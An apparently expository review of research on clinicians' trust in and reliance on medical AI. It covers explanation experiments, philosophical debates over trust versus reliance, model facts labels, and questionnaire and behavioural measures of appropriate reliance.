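In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested explanations directly. They gave 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, 17 descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant for each. Five descriptions came without advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a bad one. The researchers invented the recommendations and told participants that each came from a different model, so that they could not learn how reliable any one model was.

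The recommendations came with no explanation or with one of three kinds. The placebo explanation was only that the advice depended on the patient's diagnostic codes. The feature-based explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, as SHAP might. The heuristic explanation gave prescribing rules from experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored every possible choice from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

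| Explanation | Average score with good advice | Average score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. Good advice did not significantly improve the score with any kind of explanation. Bad advice lowered the score overall, and explanations did not appear to protect clinicians from it. The score was 0.298 when bad advice had no explanation and 0.262 when it had a feature-based one, but this difference was not significant, so it does not establish that the explanation made the bad advice more persuasive.

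The clinicians also relied too little on good advice. A clinician who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667, almost twice the actual average. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent among those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more useful.

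*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) gave explanations a better chance to work by including models with a systematic bias, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The study asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps.

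Advice from a biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heat maps should have exposed the bias, because they highlighted parts of the X-ray that had no bearing on the diagnosis. With heat maps, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. This result is stronger evidence than the antidepressant experiment against the hope that explanations would help clinicians calibrate their trust, because the heat maps showed the model's bad reasons and most clinicians apparently did not use them to reject its advice.

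Some experiments have found that explanations help. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a gain for doctors who are not radiologists when the advice was correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice and acknowledged that wrong advice might have a different effect. When all the advice is correct, any explanation that makes people follow it more often will raise accuracy. An experiment can show better calibration only if it also includes wrong advice and people reject that advice more often when it comes with an explanation.

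Even with real models, explanations have often added little beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with a prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not significant. A prescribing experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, likewise found that doctors did not follow the AI's advice significantly more when it came with an explanation. Several participants objected that the factors the AI listed did not seem physiologically plausible.

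Heat maps have been more useful for studying what a model relies on across many images than for individual patients. Tschandl and colleagues used them this way and found that the skin around one type of lesion carried useful information. Teaching students to look there improved their diagnoses.

### The case against explaining single predictions

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam drew a similar distinction in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They accepted that explanation methods can help developers examine a model's overall behaviour, but objected to using them to justify a decision about one patient.

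They argued that a heat map leaves the hardest step to the doctor, who must decide what the highlighted area means. People tend to assume that the model used the same feature they would have used. If the map highlights a patch of lung containing a shadow, a radiologist who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume that the model relied on the shadow. The explanation may also be wrong, and there is usually no way to measure its accuracy for a single patient. The doctor then has to judge two uncertain outputs instead of one. They recommended that hospitals rely on thorough testing of the model, including on patients from other places.

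Cynthia Rudin had gone further in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), which urged developers to build interpretable models from the start. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow its actual calculation. For example, a sepsis score might add two points for low blood pressure and one for a high temperature, and a nurse could check the sum. Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation can't be fully faithful to the original model, because an explanation that matched it in every case would make the original unnecessary. She also disputed that simple models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

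Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to images. A single pixel has no clinical meaning, so a short list of weighted pixels would not help a radiologist, although researchers have tried designs that compare parts of an image with known examples. An interpretable model may also be wrong. The first Epic model was of a type that people can read, and it still performed poorly in Michigan. People may not notice such errors even when the model is interpretable. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which greater transparency made a model's errors harder to detect.

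One reply to Ghassemi and her colleagues is that doctors owe patients and colleagues reasons for their decisions, and good average results do not tell a patient why a treatment suits her. Better explanations may also be possible. Afroogh and colleagues describe a review of 34 explainable AI systems in which explanations that users could question and adjust helped them most in understanding a system, but were the least common kind. The failure of heat maps therefore does not prove that every kind of explanation will fail. It does put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the next kind, since a convincing but inaccurate explanation would give the patient a false reason.

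Ghassemi also co-wrote Afroogh and colleagues' paper, which argues that research should move from post-hoc explanation towards having experts verify and certify what models do. Recent trials make that position more plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Earlier CAD had shown no such benefit in routine American use. The case for relying on the newer software rests on these results and does not require anyone to explain why the model scored a particular image as it did. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer,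 and its results apply only to the system and screening programme it tested.

### Stated uncertainty and model facts labels

A model can also give a confidence figure with each output, without giving reasons. These figures are calibrated if, for example, the model is right about 80 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 80 percent. A doctor could then accept confident outputs and examine doubtful ones herself, which a single accuracy figure does not allow. Gaube and colleagues suggested reporting confidence partly because the doctors in their experiment felt less confident when they relied on wrong advice, so a warning might have come when they already had doubts.

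The results so far are mixed. The probabilities in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment helped when the model was good. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast images, first alone and then with advice from a model that was 81 percent accurate. Each stage of advice added more information, starting with probabilities and then the tumour's estimated location. Neither trust nor accuracy rose steadily. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have hidden some of the effects.

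A model may also be most misleading when a patient is unlike those in its training data, because it can still give a high probability. Some systems therefore add a separate score for how closely a case resembles the training data. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used such a score in an online study of skin lesions with 418 members of the British public. In one example, the model gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11, which a user has to understand as a reason to doubt the melanoma score.

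Participants saw both scores and a saliency map for 15 lesions. The researchers varied what they told people beforehand. One kind of introduction demonstrated that slightly rotating or blurring an image of a lesion could greatly change the model's output. Only this kind reliably affected how well people's judgments of each case matched the model's performance. People did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases. These were lay users, so the result may not hold for dermatologists, but it suggests that seeing how a model fails can help more than seeing another explanation of its output.

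Model facts labels are meant to give clinicians this kind of information before they use a model. Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed them in 2020, based on the information that comes with a medicine. The one-page label describes what the model predicts and for which patients, where its training data came from and how accurate it was in tests. It also includes directions for use and warnings against unsuitable uses. In the portable X-ray example, a label could include a warning that the developers had trained the model at only one hospital.

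A label can work only if people read and use it. Hussain and colleagues tested similar disclosures with 32 physicians, who chose between two treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians saw results from a simulated clinical trial, then a model's prediction for the patient, and then information about the model's training and testing. When the prediction contradicted the trial, most switched to the treatment the prediction supported, often before seeing any information about the model's quality. That information raised their ratings of the model's reliability, but afterwards they largely could not describe the tests they had read about, so a label could raise trust simply by looking thorough.

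A label's usefulness also depends on the tests behind it. In 2021, a label for the Epic model could have stated the company's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and even a doctor in Michigan who read it carefully would have trusted the model too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each institution test the second version on its own patients, which would give clinicians figures for their hospital.

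## 2019 to 2026: whether AI can be trusted or only relied on

Lee and See defined trust as an attitude towards a machine, which assumes that people can trust machines. Many philosophers think people can only rely on software, as they rely on a lift, and can trust only those who can care about others or answer for what they do. This became a dispute in medical ethics around 2020, when a European Commission expert group and several companies were promoting "trustworthy AI".

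Suppose a hospital tests mammography software on its own patients and finds that it detects 90 percent of cancers. After two good years, the radiologists look only briefly at images the software has cleared. The manufacturer then updates the software without telling the hospital. The hospital takes nine in ten of its mammograms on a newer scanner and the rest on an older one. The new version does better on images from the newer scanner but much worse on images from the older one.

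| | Cancers detected before the update | Cancers detected after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Newer scanner | 90% | 95% |
| Older scanner | 90% | 50% |
| Both | 90% | 90.5% |

The manufacturer could truthfully say that the hospital's overall detection rate has risen. But a woman whose mammogram came from the older scanner learns that the software missed her cancer and that her radiologist agreed with its result, and she asks who let her down.

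### Goodwill and blame

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people means relying on their "good will toward one, as distinct from their dependable habits". Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, illustrates the difference with a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans a break-in around her routine. He relies on her, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. A man in pain who visits his doctor of 15 years does trust her, because he expects her to care what happens to him.

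Hatherley's argument about medical AI has four steps:

1. Trusting someone takes more than predicting that they will perform reliably.
2. It also takes either a belief that they have good motives towards us, or a judgment that they ought to perform and would deserve blame if they failed.
3. AI systems have no motives, and it makes no sense to blame them.
4. People can therefore rely on AI systems but can't trust them.

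Hatherley also predicts a loss of trust in medicine, because if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have a duty to defer to it, and patients will depend on something they cannot trust. The four steps alone do not support this prediction. Hatherley accepts that a thermometer has little effect on trust, because patients trust the doctor who interprets it. AI would be different only if doctors deferred to it so often that their own judgment hardly mattered. Even then, a patient could trust her doctor to explain the options honestly.

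*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three theories of trust. On the rational theory, trust is a prediction about what someone will do. The affective theory adds a belief in their goodwill, and the normative theory adds a commitment for which they are responsible. Ryan thinks that AI can meet only the conditions of the rational theory, and that this theory describes reliance rather than trust. For example, an employer may treat his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behaviour, so on the rational theory they can trust him, which seems wrong.

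Ryan also distinguishes betrayal from disappointment. We are disappointed when a lift breaks down, but a friend who reveals a secret betrays us. On this view, the software disappointed the woman, and only people could have betrayed her. When a wrong diagnosis leads to harm, Hatherley would look to the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital. Ryan warns that calling software trustworthy makes it easier for such people to escape responsibility. That is a good practical reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't settle which of them failed the woman.

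The second step is the most disputed. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, points out that people say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one. Anyone who thinks that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and that only people can betray us, has to explain why this mistake is so common. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Ordinary speakers therefore seem to see a difference that Hatherley left out when he compared trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise. Their usage does not settle whether software can owe anybody anything, which Everett and colleagues treat as a separate question.

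Other philosophers say that trustworthiness does not require goodwill. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, Simion and Kelp consider something trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to fulfil its obligations. An AI system's obligations come from its function, which depends on its designers' intentions and its history of success. Mammography software that starts missing tumours has therefore failed in an obligation. But this sense of obligation is too weak to support the grievance the woman is asking about. A heart also has a function, yet a patient with heart failure has no grievance against her heart.

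### Reliance without checking

In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) replied that Hatherley had assumed trust must be a relation between humans. They proposed that trusting a medical AI system means relying on it with little monitoring or control of what makes it trustworthy. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that an international panel of experts later agreed on a similarly minimal definition, in which trust means giving an AI system discretionary power over a task.

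Under Ferrario and colleagues' definition, radiologists who read every image in full before looking at the software's result do not trust the software, even if they use it. The radiologists in the example had come to trust it by the time of the update. The definition fits what many people mean by trust and explains why trust is useful, since checking takes time. But complacency also involves less monitoring, so we still have to ask whether the radiologists had good reason to check less. And if the definition covers only behaviour, a radiologist who doubts the software but has no time to check it also counts as trusting it.

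Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, adopt this definition and argue that if trust means relaxing one's checks, a course that teaches doctors "calibrated trust" in AI outputs encourages the habit it is supposed to prevent. They would rather teach "calibrated reliance", though they concede that the disagreement may be only about words. It mostly is, because a doctor with calibrated trust in Lee and See's sense would check poor software constantly.

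*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trust in an AI system as the belief that it will keep one or more contracts. A contract here is an explicit account of how the system should behave, not necessarily a legal document. Jacovi and colleagues argue that all human trust in AI takes this form, and that nobody can discuss it clearly without stating the contract.

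In the woman's case, whether the new version of the software meets the contract depends on the contract's wording. Both versions meet a contract to detect at least 85 percent of the hospital's cancers overall, but only the old version meets one that requires at least 85 percent on each scanner.

*Trust in AI* (2022) describes how to estimate whether a model will meet its contract. The user gathers evidence about the model's behaviour, without necessarily seeing inside it, and judges how likely the model is to succeed. The user then weighs that likelihood against the risks to decide how much human involvement to keep. In the example, the hospital's evidence was about the old version. If the software had found 180 of 200 cancers in the hospital's tests, that would be good evidence that the old version met the 85 percent contract. It would apply to the new version only as far as the two were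 alike, and the hospital did not know there was a new version.

People can also have bad reasons for believing that a system will keep its contract. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) therefore separates contractual trust from warranted trust, which results from the system's actual trustworthiness. After the update, the radiologists' trust was unwarranted for images from the older scanner, although nothing they could see had changed.

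The contract account identifies what went wrong more precisely than Hatherley's argument does, but it leaves the woman with no one to blame. A promise to announce every update would have been the most useful one, and only the manufacturer could have made it.

### Companies, hospitals and regulators

Some defenders of trust in AI already include its makers in their arguments. *Intentional machines* argues that trust in medical AI makes sense because the technology expresses human intentions. A simpler view is that we trust the people who have those intentions. Ryan accepts that people can trust the individuals and organisations behind an AI system. Users of eBay, for example, rely on its website but trust the company to deal with fraud.

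Hanhart and Zohar apply this to medicine. They think clinicians can properly trust the developer, the regulator, the hospital that bought the system and whoever monitors it there, because these parties make commitments and can break them. In their view, clinicians should rely on the output for a particular patient but not trust it, and this reliance is justified to the extent that somebody has validated the output.

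On this view, the woman may have grievances against the manufacturer, the hospital and the radiologist. The manufacturer changed the software without telling the hospital. The hospital bought a product that could change without notice, and apparently did not monitor its results separately for each scanner. The radiologist looked only briefly at the image, although two years of good results gave her some reason to. The manufacturer seems most at fault, because it alone knew about the update and could easily have announced it.

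Some of these parties may not deserve trust. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) argue that asking the public to trust the companies behind medical AI is ineffective at best and may be dangerous. Trusting a company leaves people vulnerable if it lacks goodwill, and the public has seen little evidence of any. The paper mentions care.data, a 2013 English scheme to reuse patients' primary care records for research and other purposes. People objected to the commercial interests involved and the loss of privacy, and the scheme was withdrawn. Kerasidou and colleagues reject the usual lesson that officials should have worked harder to win trust, because they think officials had not taken the objections seriously.

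Kerasidou and colleagues want governments to make companies reliable through enforceable rules and penalties. Voluntary codes of ethics are not enough, because a company's promise to follow one reassures only people who already trust it. Trust might develop later, if companies behave well under these rules. A company that announces updates only because it fears a fine resembles the employer in Ryan's example, who is reliable without being trustworthy. They would accept that for now. *AI-mediated healthcare and trust* (Alonso, Astobiza and Ortega Lozano, 2025) quotes with approval Reinhardt's similar suggestion that we may need "institutionalized forms of distrust" more than trust in AI.

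If the law had required the manufacturer to announce updates and report results for each type of scanner, the woman would have had some protection whatever the manufacturer's motives. But she couldn't inspect software companies herself, so she would have had to trust the regulator to enforce the law. Regulation therefore reduces the need to trust companies partly by shifting that trust to public bodies.

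### Reliable software and justified belief

Whether we call the radiologist's attitude trust or reliance, she needs a good reason to believe the software's result. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that she can have one even if nobody can follow how the software reached that result.

They first argue that transparency does not solve the problem. If a second program, such as one that draws heat maps, describes what the software did, the doctor needs a reason to believe that description too. If the second program is also opaque, she faces the same difficulty again, and a third program would not remove it. The argument works well against post-hoc explanations but less well against the simple scoring models that Rudin favours, which need no second program.

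Durán and Jongsma's alternative is computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Evidence that software is reliable can come from outside the algorithm, for example from tests. Sagona, Dai and colleagues make a similar point about paracetamol in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*. Scientists do not know exactly how it works, but trials and decades of use have given people good reason to take it.

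Hanhart and Zohar object that performance figures describe a population, while a doctor has to decide about one person, and that an AUC of 0.96 does not establish whether the software has classified this patient correctly. This is logically true, but it would apply equally to drug trials, which doctors reasonably use to choose treatments for individuals. The objection is more convincing when it is about which population a patient belongs to. For example, the updated software finds 90.5 percent of the hospital's cancers, but only half of those on the older scanner.

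Philosophers call this the generality problem. The woman's result can be described as coming from software reading mammograms at this hospital, which is fairly reliable, or from software reading mammograms from the older scanner, which is not. The narrower description seems right here because the scanner affects the software's accuracy. If so, the radiologist was not justified in believing that the woman's mammogram was clear, although she had no way of knowing that. The radiologist may not deserve blame for the belief, and whoever could have discovered the problem deserves it more.

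Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a justified belief alone justifies a medical decision. A doctor must also consider what would be best for the patient. If a woman has a new lump, for example, her doctor may have good reason to order more tests even after a reliable program has cleared her mammogram.

### Patients' trust in clinicians who use AI

Most of these arguments concern clinicians, who can at least see the software's output. Patients often encounter AI only through a clinician, as Sagona and colleagues note, and may never learn that an algorithm influenced their diagnosis. If they do, some may see it as a sign of up-to-date care, and others as a sign that the doctor lacks skill or is making less effort. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, most American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI. A Gallup poll the same year found that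 only about a third of Americans had confidence in the country's healthcare system, so some of the discomfort may have little to do with AI.

People appear to want a human to make the final judgment. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes an experiment by Juravle and colleagues that used imaginary diagnoses. Participants trusted human doctors more than AI. Their trust in an AI diagnosis rose when a human confirmed it, but AI confirmation hardly changed their trust in a human's diagnosis. Even learning that the AI had outperformed the doctor made little difference.

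Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested how patients' opinions of a professional depend on the way she uses AI. They asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in a deep vein, and showed them a video of a technician at work. The technician consulted reference material, asked an AI system for help, or worked while an AI system monitored the scan automatically. In some videos she made a mistake and corrected it with the help available, so every scan ended successfully.

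Participants rated the technician as more expert when AI monitored her automatically than when she asked it for help or worked without it. This may be because asking for help looked like doubt. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought less of professionals who relied on computerised decision support. They also cite work by Schaffernak and colleagues in which the type and timing of AI support affected opinions of the physician. Telling patients only that a doctor "uses AI" may therefore leave out what matters most to them.

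Kim and colleagues also combined their data with data from an earlier experiment on academic advising, for a total of 323 participants. When the human professional made a mistake, participants rated them lower on all eight measures, even though the work ended well. The mistake affected trust in the AI much less, which is reasonable because the AI had not made it.

The AI in this experiment always gave correct help, so the results do not show whom patients blame when software fails. The participants only imagined themselves as patients, and they judged a technician who took images, not a doctor who made a diagnosis. The experiment is better evidence about first impressions than about trust in a doctor the patient has known for years.

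*Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, a qualitative study, found that participants trusted AI largely because they trusted the healthcare professionals who used it. Their trust rested on earlier good experiences with professionals and on the belief that those professionals were accountable. This doesn't support Hatherley's prediction that AI will weaken trust between patients and doctors, but it doesn't refute it either, since these patients still saw professionals as responsible for their care. If doctors came to defer to AI almost automatically, patients could continue to trust them after the reasons for that trust were gone.

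### Responsibility, consent and disclosure

The choice between "trust" and "reliance" matters most if it affects who is responsible for harm. Some writers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning system does, because its makers do not fully control it. Ryan replies that a car manufacturer could not excuse a crash by saying the car made its own decision. Responsibility is easier to assign in the woman's case, because people decided to release the update and not to announce it.

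The law may not place responsibility where these arguments do. According to legal research that Kerasidou and colleagues cite, English law seems to protect technology companies while leaving clinicians answerable for defects in the AI systems they choose to use. The woman's radiologist could then be liable for a change that nobody had told her about.

Sagona and colleagues report that malpractice law in the United States protects doctors who follow the standard of care. This discourages them from using AI for more than confirming their own judgment. If using AI became the standard, doctors who ignored it might face liability instead.

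Consent raises a different problem, because it depends on what patients believe they are agreeing to. A woman who expects a radiologist to read her mammogram is broadly right if the radiologist studies the image and uses the software as a second opinion. If the radiologist only glances at images the software has cleared, she is wrong about how the hospital is screening her. How much she needs to know before consenting therefore depends more on how closely the radiologist checks the software than on whether the software counts as AI.

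Hospitals may hesitate to tell patients about AI because some patients will trust their doctors less. Silence might preserve that trust, but only by withholding information patients would consider important. Telling patients also has limits, because even if the woman had known about the update, she could not have judged its effect on her scan. The manufacturer's duty to inform the hospital would have protected her better than a longer consent form, since the hospital could have repeated its tests on both scanners before using the new version. She would still need to learn afterwards that software had helped to read her mammogram, or she would have no reason to ask about an update and would probably blame the radiologist alone.

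## How trust and reliance have been measured

Researchers can ask a clinician how much she trusts a machine, or count how often she follows its advice. Lee used both methods in his simulated pasteurisation plant, but many later researchers used only questionnaires. More recent studies focus more on behaviour, partly because people's answers have not reliably predicted what they do.

### A questionnaire made from words

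The best-known questionnaire is a set of 12 statements that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, call it the most frequently used self-report measure in the field. Earlier questionnaires reflected their authors' theories of trust, but Jian and her colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word. Their report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), describes their method.

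The researchers first collected 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English judged which words were related to trust, and the researchers added words from the students' own descriptions of it. Next, 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Some considered trust in machines, some trust in other people, and some trust in general. Finally, 30 people compared the 30 most strongly related words in pairs, 435 in all. One question was how similar "love" and "sneaky" were in the context of automated systems. The researchers grouped the words judged similar and based the 12 statements on the groups for trust in machines.

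Users rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". Five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the unfavourable ratings, so a 2 for wariness counts as a 6 for trust.

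Some of the wording in the scale by Jian and colleagues suits a colleague better than a program. A radiologist may think that her software misses small tumours, but she is unlikely to call it underhanded. She therefore gives the statement about underhandedness a 1, which is reverse-scored as a 7 for trust. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales note that people rated single words during development, and that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements. The reviewers also found no definition of trust and no test of the scale's reliability or validity.

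"I am familiar with the system" is another doubtful item. Familiarity was unrelated to trust in the students' ratings, but Jian and colleagues kept the word because earlier questionnaires used it. The next group of raters placed it among the five words most related to trust in machines, so the evidence is mixed. Still, a nurse who has struggled with bad software for ten years would give this item a 7, which would raise her trust score.

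The scale may also produce scores that are too high. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. The order of the statements might contribute, because the unfavourable ones all come first and a user who has just denied that the software is deceptive and harmful may be more willing to praise it.

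Later testing has been more favorable to the scale. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found in two studies that it was a valid and reliable measure of trust in AI. Their main criticism was that 12 items are often too many for researchers who need to measure trust repeatedly, and they tested a shorter version.

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites, because people tended to rate a word low for one when they rated it high for the other (a correlation of −0.95 for machines). That is good evidence about what the words mean, but a person might still feel both trust and distrust. A doctor can trust her software's readings of ordinary chest X-rays and distrust its readings of X-rays taken after surgery. Visser and colleagues cite work that describes this combination as pursuing opportunities while monitoring the risks.

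A newer medical questionnaire measures trust and distrust separately. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a scale for lay people who have received a particular piece of health advice from an AI tool. Its developers thought that existing questionnaires measured trust in technology generally, or how trustworthy a system seemed, but not whether the user was willing to follow the advice. They found that trust and distrust were separate but highly related. The scale suits patients who have asked a chatbot for advice better than the clinicians who see them afterwards.

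### Counting what people do with advice

Behavioural measures need no questionnaire. Most come from experiments in which a person answers, sees the advice, and then answers again.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the advice, divided by all answers |
| Switching | Changes to the advised answer, divided by cases where the first answer differed from the advice |
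| Weight of advice | How far an estimate moved towards the advice, divided by how far apart the two were at first |
| Overrides of wrong advice | Wrong recommendations that the person rejected, divided by all wrong recommendations |

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves a numerical estimate toward the advice they are given. If a doctor puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20 percent, the software puts it at 60 percent, and she settles on 30 percent, she has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that measures such as switching and weight of advice describe how much people rely on AI, and that it is harder to measure whether they rely on it appropriately. In this example, whether the doctor should have given the software's estimate more or less weight depends on whether the patient has sepsis.

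Overrides are more informative when researchers count them separately for right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode 40.0 percent of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper therefore warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

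### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Even separate counts include answers that the person would have given without the software. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by leaving out every case in which the person's first answer matched the advice. They then defined two measures for the remaining cases:

- Relative AI reliance is the number of times the person rightly switched to the advice, divided by the number of cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
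- Relative self-reliance is the number of times she rightly refused the advice, divided by the number of cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1. A person who always switches scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a person who never switches scores the reverse.

Suppose a clinician decides whether each of 100 chest X-rays shows pneumonia, then sees advice from software and can change her answers. Her first answer and the software's are both right on 74 X-rays and both wrong on 4. Only she is right on 6, and only the software is right on 16. After seeing the advice, she switches to the software's correct answer on 12 of the 16 and keeps her own correct answer on 3 of the 6. She changes nothing where they agreed.

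| | Cases | Clinician alone | Accepting all advice | Perfect selection | This clinician with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Only the clinician right | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 100 | 80 | 90 | 96 | 89 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75 and her relative self-reliance is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The advice raised her score from 80 to 89, but she would have scored 90 by accepting every recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate only if a person using the AI does better than either the person or the AI alone, so hers was not. She would have met this standard if she had resisted five of the six wrong recommendations, or followed 14 of the 16 right ones.

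The simpler measures are less useful. She switched to the software's answer in 15 of the 22 cases where they disagreed, or 68 percent, but that rate doesn't show whether she was right to switch. Another clinician with the same rate could score 95 if every switch was right, or 83 if six were wrong.

Leaving out her first answers would also make her look more gullible than she was. Her final answer repeated the software's mistake in seven of the ten cases it got wrong, but in four of those seven she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, as the residents who read ECGs often did.

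Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a proper statistical basis. They separate how often a person follows the advice from how well she judges when to follow it. Their distinction applies roughly to this example. She switched 15 times, one fewer than perfect selection requires, and would have lost only one point if she had chosen the right 15 cases. She lost the other six points by switching in the wrong cases, an instance of what Lee and See call poor resolution. Encouraging her to follow the software a little more or less often would not recover those six points unless she also chose better.

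Researchers need to report both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because an intervention can improve one while worsening the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The size of both effects was very uncertain.

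The measures can also rest on very few cases. The clinician's self-reliance score of 0.5 is based on six of the 100 X-rays. If she usually resisted only 30 percent of wrong advice, she would still resist it in at least three of six cases about a quarter of the time. Experimenters often address this by including many more errors than the software would normally make, but people may then learn to distrust it.

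### Eye movements and other signals from the body

Eye tracking can show whether, before deciding, a clinician looked at the part of the X-ray that contradicted the software, and for how long. Ratings and answers do not show this, and it is helpful for studying complacency. If the same radiologists spend less time on the unmarked parts of an image when the software is on, that is fairly direct evidence that they search less with it.

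The time a radiologist spends looking at an image is hard to interpret as a measure of trust. A short look may mean that she trusts the software, that the image is easy, or that her shift is about to end, and a long look doesn't prove that she checked carefully.

Other signals are less directly related to trust. Skin conductance rises with sweating, and so with arousal, but a doctor's arousal may come from doubt about the software, a dying patient, or a ringing phone. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to track changes in the brain's blood oxygen. Both may help researchers study mental effort.

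Much of the discussion of methods such as skin conductance and eye tracking concerns driving. *Trust in automated vehicles* compares them with questionnaires and behavioural measures, and treats construct validity (whether a measure captures what it is supposed to) as the main criterion. A change in skin conductance would support a claim about trust only if it tracked changes in people's ratings and reliance while researchers held workload and danger constant. Eye tracking needs less of this supporting evidence when the claim is only about where people looked.

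### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Questionnaires are easier to use than any of these methods, but trust ratings often predict reliance poorly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked people how far they relied on an AI system and compared their ratings with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation.

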